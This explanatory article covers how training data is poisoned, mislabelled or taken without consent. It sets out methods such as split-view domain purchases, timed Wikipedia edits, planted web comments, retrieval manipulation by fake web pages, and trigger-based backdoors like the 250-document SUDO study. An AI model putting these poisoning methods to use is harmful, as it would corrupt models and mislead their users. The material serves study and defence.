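# Poisoned, mislabelled and non-consensual training data as sources of AI error and bias

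## How models learn from data and how the data can be faulty

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. Developers collect these examples and use them to set the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT has billions of parameters and is trained mostly on text from the web. The model can therefore repeat errors and prejudices in its training data, including falsehoods planted by an attacker. Companies also often copy the data without asking, and many people object to this on grounds of fairness and law, which can apply even when the data contains no errors.

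"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but is nonsense. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The digitisation process read across a column break and joined "vegetative" to "electron". A second mistake helped spread the phrase. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used it in English, apparently in place of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By February 2025 nearly two dozen articles contained the phrase, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn research, and the publisher Elsevier was defending its use in one of them.

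Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had picked up the phrase by giving several of them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, consistently supplied the nonsense term. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, did. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, based on what is public about each model's training data. This is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish the exact contents of its training sets.

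### What training does

Training usually begins with random parameters, so the first outputs are noise. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes the Little Language Machine, a classroom tool that lets students watch a small model go from random characters to increasingly coherent text within minutes.

What happens in those minutes is a repeated correction. The training program compares the model's output for an example with the answer in the data and computes a number, the loss, which is larger the worse the match. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats. For n examples with inputs x and answers y, and parameters w, the quantity to minimise is

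L(w) = (1/n) × [loss(x₁, y₁; w) + loss(x₂, y₂; w) + … + loss(xₙ, yₙ; w)]

Developers often add a penalty to the loss to keep the parameters from fitting the examples too closely, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives this form for classifiers in general. Because the loss is an average over the examples, each shift in the parameters is an average too. Each example pulls the parameters towards values that would reproduce it, and the trained model is a compromise among these pulls. The formula uses whatever y the dataset contains, whether or not it is true.

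A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Suppose a phrase occurs four times in the training text, three times before "scanning" and once, by mistake, before "vegetative". The model gets the lowest average loss by giving them probabilities of 75% and 25%. A model that fits this data perfectly, and picks words in proportion to their probabilities, will repeat the mistake a quarter of the time it writes a word after that phrase. On a subject that few pages discuss, a handful of bad pages can make up most of the examples.

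Language models go through this process in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses text mostly from the web, and no person has to supply the answers because the next token in the text is the answer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller, chosen set of examples. People write good replies to sample requests, or compare several replies and mark the best one, and the developer adjusts the model to match. The answer attached to an example is its label, which may be the category of a photograph, the solution to a problem or the preferred reply.

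Developers test a trained model on examples held out of training to estimate generalisation, which is how well the model does on data it has not seen. This catches many errors, but if the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, they probably contain the same mistakes, and a model that has learned a wrong label is marked correct for repeating it. Ordinary tests also miss a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Without the trigger, the model stays as accurate as before, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*.

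### Where the fault came from and who agreed

Lists of problems with training data tend to mix doubts about whether a developer was entitled to the data with doubts about whether the data will make the model go wrong. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) name private information and copyrighted content, which are problems of entitlement, in the same sentence as low-quality sources, malicious triggers and biased patterns, which can cause model errors. A single document can have both kinds of problem.

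A fault in training data may be planted deliberately or introduced by accident, or the data may accurately record a prejudice that the society around it already held. Data with any of these faults, or none, may be used with or without the consent of the people who made it or whom it describes.

| | Collected with permission | Collected without permission |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Books that a publisher licenses to a developer | Accurate newspaper articles that a developer copies from the web |
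| Planted | Malicious files that attackers send to a security service | Pictures that an artist alters to harm any model that scrapes them |
| Accidental | A paid annotator's slip of the mouse | A misread column break in a scraped journal page |
| Inherited from society | Ratings by willing annotators who share a prejudice | Stereotypes in scraped web text |

Accurate data taken without consent shows most clearly that consent and accuracy are separate problems. NIST reports that researchers recovered fragments of a copyrighted *New York Times* article by giving language models one sentence from it and letting them continue. The ability to reproduce training examples this closely is called memorisation. The newspaper had not agreed to the use of its work and sued OpenAI in 2023, but a faithful copy of its text is not an accuracy problem.

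The reverse case, false data given willingly, is common in computer security, and asking for permission does not prevent it. Firms that build malware detectors need malware samples and accept files from outside. An attacker can submit files designed to mislead the detector, which the firm's own antivirus tools then label. Fine-tuning data has a similar weakness. Organisations often rely on crowd workers or open-source volunteers to write it, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that attackers can mix in their own contributions because submissions are difficult to vet.

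Scraping data without consent may be lawful or unlawful, depending on the country, the material and the purpose.

### Random error and bias

Two datasets with the same number of labelling mistakes can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on where the mistakes fall. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 job applications from qualified people, 100 of them women, and 100 applications are wrongly labelled "unqualified". If the mistakes fall at random, about 10 women and 90 men are mislabelled. About 90% of the labels in each group are still correct, so a model that predicts the more common label accepts everyone. If all 100 mistakes fall on the women instead, the overall error rate is still 10%, but a model that can infer an applicant's sex from the text will reject every woman.

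Random errors in the data pull the model's parameters in different directions and partly cancel, especially when there are many examples. In a small dataset they may not cancel, but a developer can often reduce their effect by adding more good data. Errors that lean in one direction add up, and collecting more data with the same lean does not help. Here, bias means either such a lean or errors that fall more heavily on one group.

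In 2018 Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress with criminals, and the false matches disproportionately involved lawmakers of colour. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* presents this as bias inherited from unbalanced training data, but that explanation is an inference from the software's output. A matching threshold set too low would also produce false matches, although it would not by itself explain why some groups got more of them.

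### From spam filters to the web

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines data poisoning as manipulating training data so that the standard learning procedure serves the attacker's objective. The attacker chooses which errors to introduce, while the training program still runs correctly.

Attacks on machine learning are older than language models. In 2004 researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could get it past a filter. Biggio and Roli tell this history in detail. This kind of attack, called evasion, changes only the message, whereas poisoning changes the filter itself. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms and misled it about what to look for. Blaine Nelson and colleagues then poisoned spam filters with spam that contained long runs of words from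 legitimate mail, which made the filters block more legitimate mail. Such systems were easy to reach because their operators kept them up to date. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that classifiers are open to poisoning when operators retrain them on data collected during use. Anyone who can send an email can therefore offer a training example to a spam filter that is retrained this way.

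Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, turned the search for the most damaging example into a calculation. A support vector machine sorts inputs into two classes by drawing a boundary between them, and the examples at or near the boundary determine where it runs. The attacker adds one example, with a label of the attacker's choosing, and looks for the version of it that maximises

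sum over k of max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here the xₖ are separate validation examples, yₖ is the correct class (+1 or −1), and f is the machine's score after training on the added example. A term is zero when the machine classifies that example correctly by a sufficient margin. The attacker starts with a genuine example, flips its label, and retrains the machine with it. The attacker then calculates which small change to the example would raise the sum fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process until the gain is negligible.

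Biggio and colleagues tested how much one mislabelled training example could harm a classifier of handwritten digits, altering the image in steps to increase the classifier's errors. In one run, the example was a 7 labelled as a 1, and its lower stroke gradually straightened until it looked more like a 1. With 100 training images, a single such example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label alone, the first step of each run, did much less, so most of the damage came from altering the image. The attacker knew the entire training set, which the researchers acknowledge is generally unrealistic. The result is a worst case for a small classifier and does not carry over directly to a model with trillions of training tokens.

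Backdoors followed in 2017, when an attack called BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the classifier later misread any image with the patch. By then training sets were moving to the scale of the web. Common Crawl has been archiving pages since 2008 and held more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes) when Baack (2024) studied it in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, which is more than any staff could read. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) starts from the premise that malicious text can enter training unnoticed at such a scale. An attacker may not need much of it, since one joint study, reported by ITPro, opened a backdoor in a language model with 250 documents.

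### False text that a model only looks up

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they can also repeat falsehoods that were never in their training data. Software adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input alongside the user's question, and the model uses both to write its reply. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model's parameters.

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking himself the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The security expert Bruce Schneier retold the story in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) and added that creating a website is all it takes to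 poison the data.

The title is almost certainly wrong about the mechanism. A day is far too short for a developer to collect a new page, train a large model on it and release the result. Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* gives a better explanation, which is that the trick works on tools that search the internet for answers missing from their training data. An imitator's failure fits this explanation. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a rival ranking with herself on top, but the AI tool she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He attributed the difference to his greater weight in search results.

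False pages that a model finds through search need a different remedy from those it was trained on. A search company can demote or delete a false page, and the next answer may already be free of it, but this does not change a model that has already trained on the page. After Germain's test, Google extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to *AI-чатботи легко обманути* on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, although researchers could still make similar tricks work.

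An error that a chatbot learned in training can look identical to one it has just looked up. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye and skin complaint, "bixonimania", and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, as Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Several popular chatbots later treated it as a real condition, but they could have done so either because the fake studies were in their training data or because they found them through search. Running the same model with search switched off would help to settle which. GPT-3 had no search tool when it completed the snippets with the microscopy phrase, so in that model, at least, the phrase came from training data.

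## How outside text gets into a training set

Before a language model trains on a web page, a series of programs called a data pipeline downloads the page, pulls out its text and determines whether to keep it. These programs discard most of what they receive.

### From web page to training document

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each one. Many developers start from Common Crawl's archive instead of running their own crawler. The October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. Sites can refuse the crawler, so the archive is a large sample of the web. Common Crawl saves each page as the web server sends it, without running the scripts that load advertisements and other changing content.

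A saved page mixes the article with menus, buttons and layout code, and a program called an extractor tries to keep only the article. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same pages through three common extractors and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. Extractors can also introduce errors. One of the three, Resiliparse, sometimes merges the columns of a table, which is close to the mistake that produced "vegetative electron microscopy". Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on general language tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice the difference.

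The later steps are easiest to follow in an open project. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) prepared Dolma 3, the public training data for its language model. Ai2 started with documents from 104 Common Crawl archives, and many of the documents were duplicates.

| Step | What it removes | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Menus, layout and code | 252.6 billion |
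| Rules and language filter | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only in details such as a header | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | Standard text that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality and topic selection | Pages with low quality scores, and surplus pages on some topics | 3.15 billion |

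About one document in 80 reached the final training mix. Much of the loss comes from removing duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another pipeline for Common Crawl data, in which removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only 2.3 billion more.

None of the steps in the table checks whether a page is accurate. The rules examine its form. Deduplication finds near-copies and keeps the most recently crawled one, which may be the corrected version or the vandalised one. The quality score comes from a small classifier that Ai2 trained to distinguish good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples were mainly instructions with answers, chatbot conversations and replies from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A page therefore scores high when its wording resembles a helpful explanation, and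 a confident but wrong explanation can score as high as a correct one.

Intent is harder still to filter for, because an honest mistake and a planted one can be worded identically. Processing time also limits filtering. Ai2 had billions of documents to process and replaced its own topic classifier with a simpler one to save time. Looking up every claim on every page would take far more work than sorting pages by topic.

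### What filters do with deliberate errors

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested filters on deliberately faulty material from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and computer code for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Three annotators checked a sample and found defects in 66.5% of the code documents, such as broken logic or calls to functions that do not exist. The filters for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from the software site GitHub. Of the checked documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same proportion as before filtering. StarCoder2 takes its code from software repositories, not web pages, so the faulty code would reach it only if somebody uploaded it to a repository.

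The results for ordinary text look better, but the filters tested were removing a style of writing, including correct examples of it. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filters of three open datasets made from Common Crawl. These kept 50.8% (C4), 13.0% (FineWeb) and 0.1% (DCLM) of the poisoned text from Poison Fountain, which mostly imitates technical documentation, and 55.3%, 0.3% and 0.2% of real technical documentation. Most of the poisoned text they removed broke a rule requiring most words in a document to contain a letter.

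Some of this material has already reached a training set. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl's archives from the first half of 2026, all from three sites run by the makers of such tools. In FineWeb, they found one page from a maze of machine-generated pages designed to waste crawlers' time. It contained the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. This was one page among the more than 443 million documents they searched, and they did not train a model to test whether such pages have any effect.

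A few recent pipelines try to judge accuracy. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses a language model to score every web page for factual accuracy, along with qualities such as grammar and depth. *CORTEX* (2026) also includes factual accuracy in its quality assessment, and its comparison of pipelines marks DCLM and C4 as not assessing it. Such scores may miss many errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same definitions of a defect that their human annotators had used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators reached 0.92 among themselves. Models may do better on ordinary web mistakes than on errors deliberately disguised as normal documentation.

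### Lists of links and Wikipedia snapshots

To be sure of reaching a training set, an attacker needs a source that developers are known to use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found ways to poison two such sources, image collections and Wikipedia.

The makers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, which would cost too much to store or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user then downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. The dataset will still pair the new image with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maker of the dataset and its later users see different content. In 2023, an attacker could have gained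 control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of these large datasets, for $60. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that could have been bought for $1,000.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

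Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Dataset builders, however, use periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever each article said when it was copied. Because the copying followed a published schedule and a fixed order, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied. They estimated from past edits, without making any themselves, that well-timed changes could get into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. These figures don't account for bans and limits on rapid editing, which would have stopped many of the changes.

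Both weaknesses have since received attention. Six of the image datasets now publish a hash for each picture, a short code computed from its file. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches, and a user's software can discard the picture. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommended hashes, regular re-checking by dataset makers and snapshots verified by a trusted party (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

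Checking images against hashes can also discard many harmless ones, though. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although this was one of the two datasets in which they had found no attack. Websites routinely resize and re-encode images, which changes the hash just as tampering does. Three datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their findings had no hashes.

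For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot back until editors had reviewed it, or copying the articles in random order. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so with random copying spread over 24 hours, a badly timed edit would usually be gone before the copy was made. The share of articles protected would be

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now lists the old snapshot files as deprecated and offers a newer kind of export. It is unclear whether the new exports are harder to time.

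Wikipedia's share of the training data has also shrunk. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. In the final mix for *Olmo 3*, Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of tokens. But Ai2 used a copy from March 2023, so a bad edit in that snapshot would still have been in the training data more than two years later.

### How often a planted comment would get through

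Most training text now comes from the wider web, where an attacker cannot know which pages a developer will keep. Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington set out to estimate the odds in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

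P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders add text. For those pages, P(captured) is the chance that the added text is still there after crawling and extraction. For pages where it is still there, P(not filtered) is the chance that the page passes the filters.

For the first number, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took the stored copies of such pages, replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own, and ran Resiliparse. The new text survived in 71.9% of cases. Finally they applied filters from Dolma 3. The general rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder, which leaves 5.5%. Together:

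0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is roughly one crawled page in 740. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more of the data than all of Wikipedia. They also say an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place the 250 documents that other researchers found were enough for a backdoor.

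The 0.13% can't be compared directly with Wikipedia's 0.067%, because the first is a share of all crawled pages and the second is a share of the much smaller pool left after filtering and deduplication. The affected pages would probably make up more than 0.13% of that smaller pool. But the 0.13% is based on the assumption that the attacker posts on every page with a comment section. The planted text also averaged under 38 words per page, so its share of the words would be far smaller than its share of the documents.

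The first factor is probably too high as well. It counts every page with comments, even those where a stranger cannot easily post. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429, or 23%, accepted them without an account. If only those pages were counted, and they passed the later steps at the same rate, the result would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. A determined attacker can still create an account where one is required, so the true exposure could lie between the two figures. It could also be lower, because spam protection may block some posts. The researchers could not see that protection in saved pages, and they did not test it by posting on live websites for fear of harming them.

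The filtering figures come from one open pipeline. Commercial laboratories may crawl and filter differently. Li, Gardner and colleagues found little overlap between extractors, which suggests that changing the extractor alone could alter which pages get through. The estimate still shows that outside text can get into a training set, and roughly how much does in the case of Dolma 3.

### Why comments survive and advertisements do not

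The server usually sends comments as part of the page's text, so the crawler saves them and the extractor tends to treat them as content. The filters then score the whole page, so a few planted sentences under a well-written article barely change the score. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

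Advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, and Graf and colleagues expected that they might work the same way. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement arrives only when a browser runs the page's scripts. The researchers then reloaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running. Most slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate document inside a frame, whose contents are inaccessible from the surrounding page. About 6% contained readable text, but it consisted of automatic topic links from Google and stray pieces of code, none of which came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own content.

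### Rewriting by another model

Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poisoned data, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in documents that had already passed the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | How often it survived rewriting |
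|---|---|
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |
| The trigger phrase attached to the harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Strings of random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing a passage changes its wording but keeps its meaning. It destroys most backdoors, because they often depend on an exact string of characters, but about two-thirds of false claims remained after the text was rewritten in the style of an encyclopedia. Developers who rewrite their data to improve it therefore get some protection against backdoors, but much less against propaganda.

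### Filtering by source

A page's wording is a poor guide to its truth, so most proposed defences rely on where the text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that extractors recognise comment sections and either remove them or filter them separately from the article. This would block the route they measured but lose some useful text, because readers' contributions include good explanations as well as spam. Ai2, for example, used forum replies as examples of high-quality text when it trained its own classifier.

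They also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. To do this, a developer must record each document's source, known as its provenance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance recommends keeping such records for all AI training data, in a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed. If a source later turns out to be bad, the developer can find everything that came from it, although provenance cannot establish that a document was accurate.

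Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. But web pages change constantly for innocent reasons, so a system that flagged every change would mostly flag harmless ones. When Carlini and colleagues re-examined LAION-400M about five months after its release, some 175 million of its images had changed, and none of the changes they inspected looked malicious.

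Website owners could block some poisoned text before crawlers collect it, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. The publishing software WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, so improving its default settings could protect a large part of the web.

Carlini and colleagues saw no complete solution for the web as a whole, because it has no trusted original copy to check against and no editor overseeing it. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. The same test could be applied to text, where it would catch a false claim that appears on only one page, but it would be less effective against an error that people had already copied in good faith, such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

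## How much bad data it takes to change a model

Poisoned text is usually a tiny share of a training set, and its effect depends on what it is meant to do. If it is meant to make the model worse in general, clean examples dilute it, so the damage shrinks as the poisoned share does. A backdoor can work at a far smaller share. In experiments so far, its success has depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

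### What a small share of poison does to an average

Researchers often analyse poisoning as a mixture. A share e of the training examples, the poison rate, comes from the attacker, and the rest are clean. (Here e is not the mathematical constant 2.718.) Because the training loss is an average over all the examples, it splits into two parts:

L(w) = (1 − e) × L_clean(w) + e × L_poison(w)

L_clean is the average loss on the clean examples, and L_poison is the average loss on the poisoned ones.

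Take a model with a single parameter w, which predicts the value w for every example. If the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true value, the best w is the average of the data. Suppose the clean points scatter around 0, at an average squared distance of 1, and every poisoned point lies at 10. With a poison rate of 1%:

w = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

The clean error is the average squared distance from w to the clean points. It was 1 without poison and is now 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. Other poison rates give:

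| Poison rate | Shift in w | Added clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

The parameter w shifts by 10e because each poisoned point moves it by the same amount. The clean error grows by 100e², so doubling the poison quadruples the added error. The growth is quadratic because w starts at the value with the lowest clean error, where the error curve is almost flat and a small shift adds very little error.

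The effect of poisoned points depends on their distance as well as their share of the data. Moving them from 10 to 100 shifts w as much as using ten times as many at 10.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, proved that the same pattern holds for a broad class of smooth models with any number of parameters. For one parameter, their formulas reduce to:

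shift in w ≈ −e × g / h

added clean error ≈ ½ × k × (shift in w)²

All three quantities are measured at the clean solution, the value of w that training would reach without poison. g is the slope of the poison loss minus the slope of the clean loss, h is the curvature of the clean loss, and k is the curvature of the error on clean test data. In the averaging example, g is −20 and both h and k are 2, which again gives 10e and 100e². When the clean loss curves steeply, even a small shift raises the loss on the clean examples substantially, so the poison moves the parameter less.

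### General quality in real training runs

Halder and colleagues also measured the damage in language models, and it did not follow the squared law. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with various amounts of poison. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same design, number of training tokens and training schedule. The poison was short chats in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger. In some runs the reply was random characters, and in others it was a French translation of English text.

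This poison could teach a backdoor, but the researchers looked at something else, which was how well each model predicted ordinary clean text. They used perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The damage D is the relative increase:

D = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

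If poison raises perplexity from 20 to 21, D is 5%. Across poison rates, the results approximately fitted a power law:

D ≈ C × eᵃ

Under the squared law, the exponent a would be 2. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it varied during training and with model size. The researchers describe it as starting near 1 early in training, then falling in the smaller models and rising in the larger ones.

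The exponent, a, matters most to a developer who tests a model with a lot of poison and wants to predict the effect of a little. If the poison rate drops to a hundredth, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when a is 2, but only by 1,000 when a is 1.5 and by 100 when a is 1. Assuming that a is 2 could therefore make light poisoning look much safer than it is. Because the exponent drifts, a short run on a small model is also a poor guide to a long run on a large one.

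### Why the exponent is a puzzle

The proof that smooth models cannot produce a non-integer exponent assumes that the clean and poison losses are analytic, which means that a power series can describe them exactly near the clean solution. It also assumes that the clean solution lies at the bottom of a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, and that the error on clean test data is lowest at the same point.

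Under these assumptions, the trained parameters are themselves a power series in the poison rate:

w = w₀ + w₁e + w₂e² + …

Substituting this series into the formula for the test error gives another series with only whole-number powers of e. The e term is zero because the test error is flat at w₀, so the e² term is generally the largest when e is small. Such a series cannot have a leading term like e to the power 1.5, so a true non-integer exponent means that at least one assumption fails.

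A fitted exponent may not be the true one, though. Suppose the damage is exactly e + 100e², where e is the poison rate. At a rate of 1% the damage is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and at 2% it is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. Doubling the poison rate triples the damage, so a fit over that range gives an exponent of about 1.6, although the formula contains only whole-number powers. A term in e appears when training stops before the model reaches its lowest possible clean error. Halder and colleagues argue that this does not explain the exponents of their larger models.

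They propose heavy-tailed data instead. In such data, extreme examples are rare but still common enough to carry much of the useful information. A learner that ignores everything beyond some cutoff t loses part of that information, and raising t recovers it but also gives extreme poisoned examples more influence. In a simple case, the lost information causes an error of about 1/t and the poison causes one of about e × t. The two are equal when

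t = 1/√e

At that cutoff, each error is √e, where e is the poison rate. The damage grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to e. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, the best cutoff is 100 and each error is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the damage is then about 0.0001, compared with 0.00000001 if it were proportional to e².

More generally, if the lost information shrinks as t to the power −β and the poison's influence grows as t to the power γ, the exponent is

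a = 2β / (β + γ)

With β = 2 and γ = 1, for example, a is 4/3.

Halder and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified regression model, and their simulations agreed. They also found that the exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter. Many clean examples per parameter dilute the poison, but if a parameter receives only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate it, and the poison rate then determines how many parameters are affected. For one type of heavy tail, this changes the exponent from 1 to ½.

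The idea that language models behave like this simplified model is a hypothesis. Training changes a model quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat. Stopping after a limited time leaves the model only partly adjusted in the flattest directions, which could act like a cutoff. If enough directions are nearly flat, the balance described above would follow. Curvature measurements of one model with about 168 million parameters showed signs of such a heavy tail of nearly flat directions, although part of the calculation was numerically unreliable.

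Halder and colleagues' explanation also assumes that real training runs happen to stop near the balance point. At any fixed training length, their formula for the damage contains only terms in e and e², so the measured curves could still be a blend of the two. They present the explanation as one plausible mechanism with several untested assumptions.

### Backdoors and the number of documents

The amount of bad data that damages a model's general quality is a poor guide to the amount needed to plant a backdoor. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption.

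Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, the researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

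Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, they compared the perplexity of the models' continuations of 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

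With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size, and with 250 it worked at every size. The approximate results for 250 documents, with the perplexity figures from Anthropic's description of its charts, were:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
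| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share of the training data is more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the smallest model had the weakest backdoor. If dilution by clean data were decisive, it would have had the strongest. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between sizes almost vanished, and all four models ended with increases of about 355 to 460. When the clean data was halved or doubled, the gibberish still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

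An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used here. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of that dataset. In the averaging example, that poison rate would raise the clean error by less than a billionth, but here it was enough for a backdoor.

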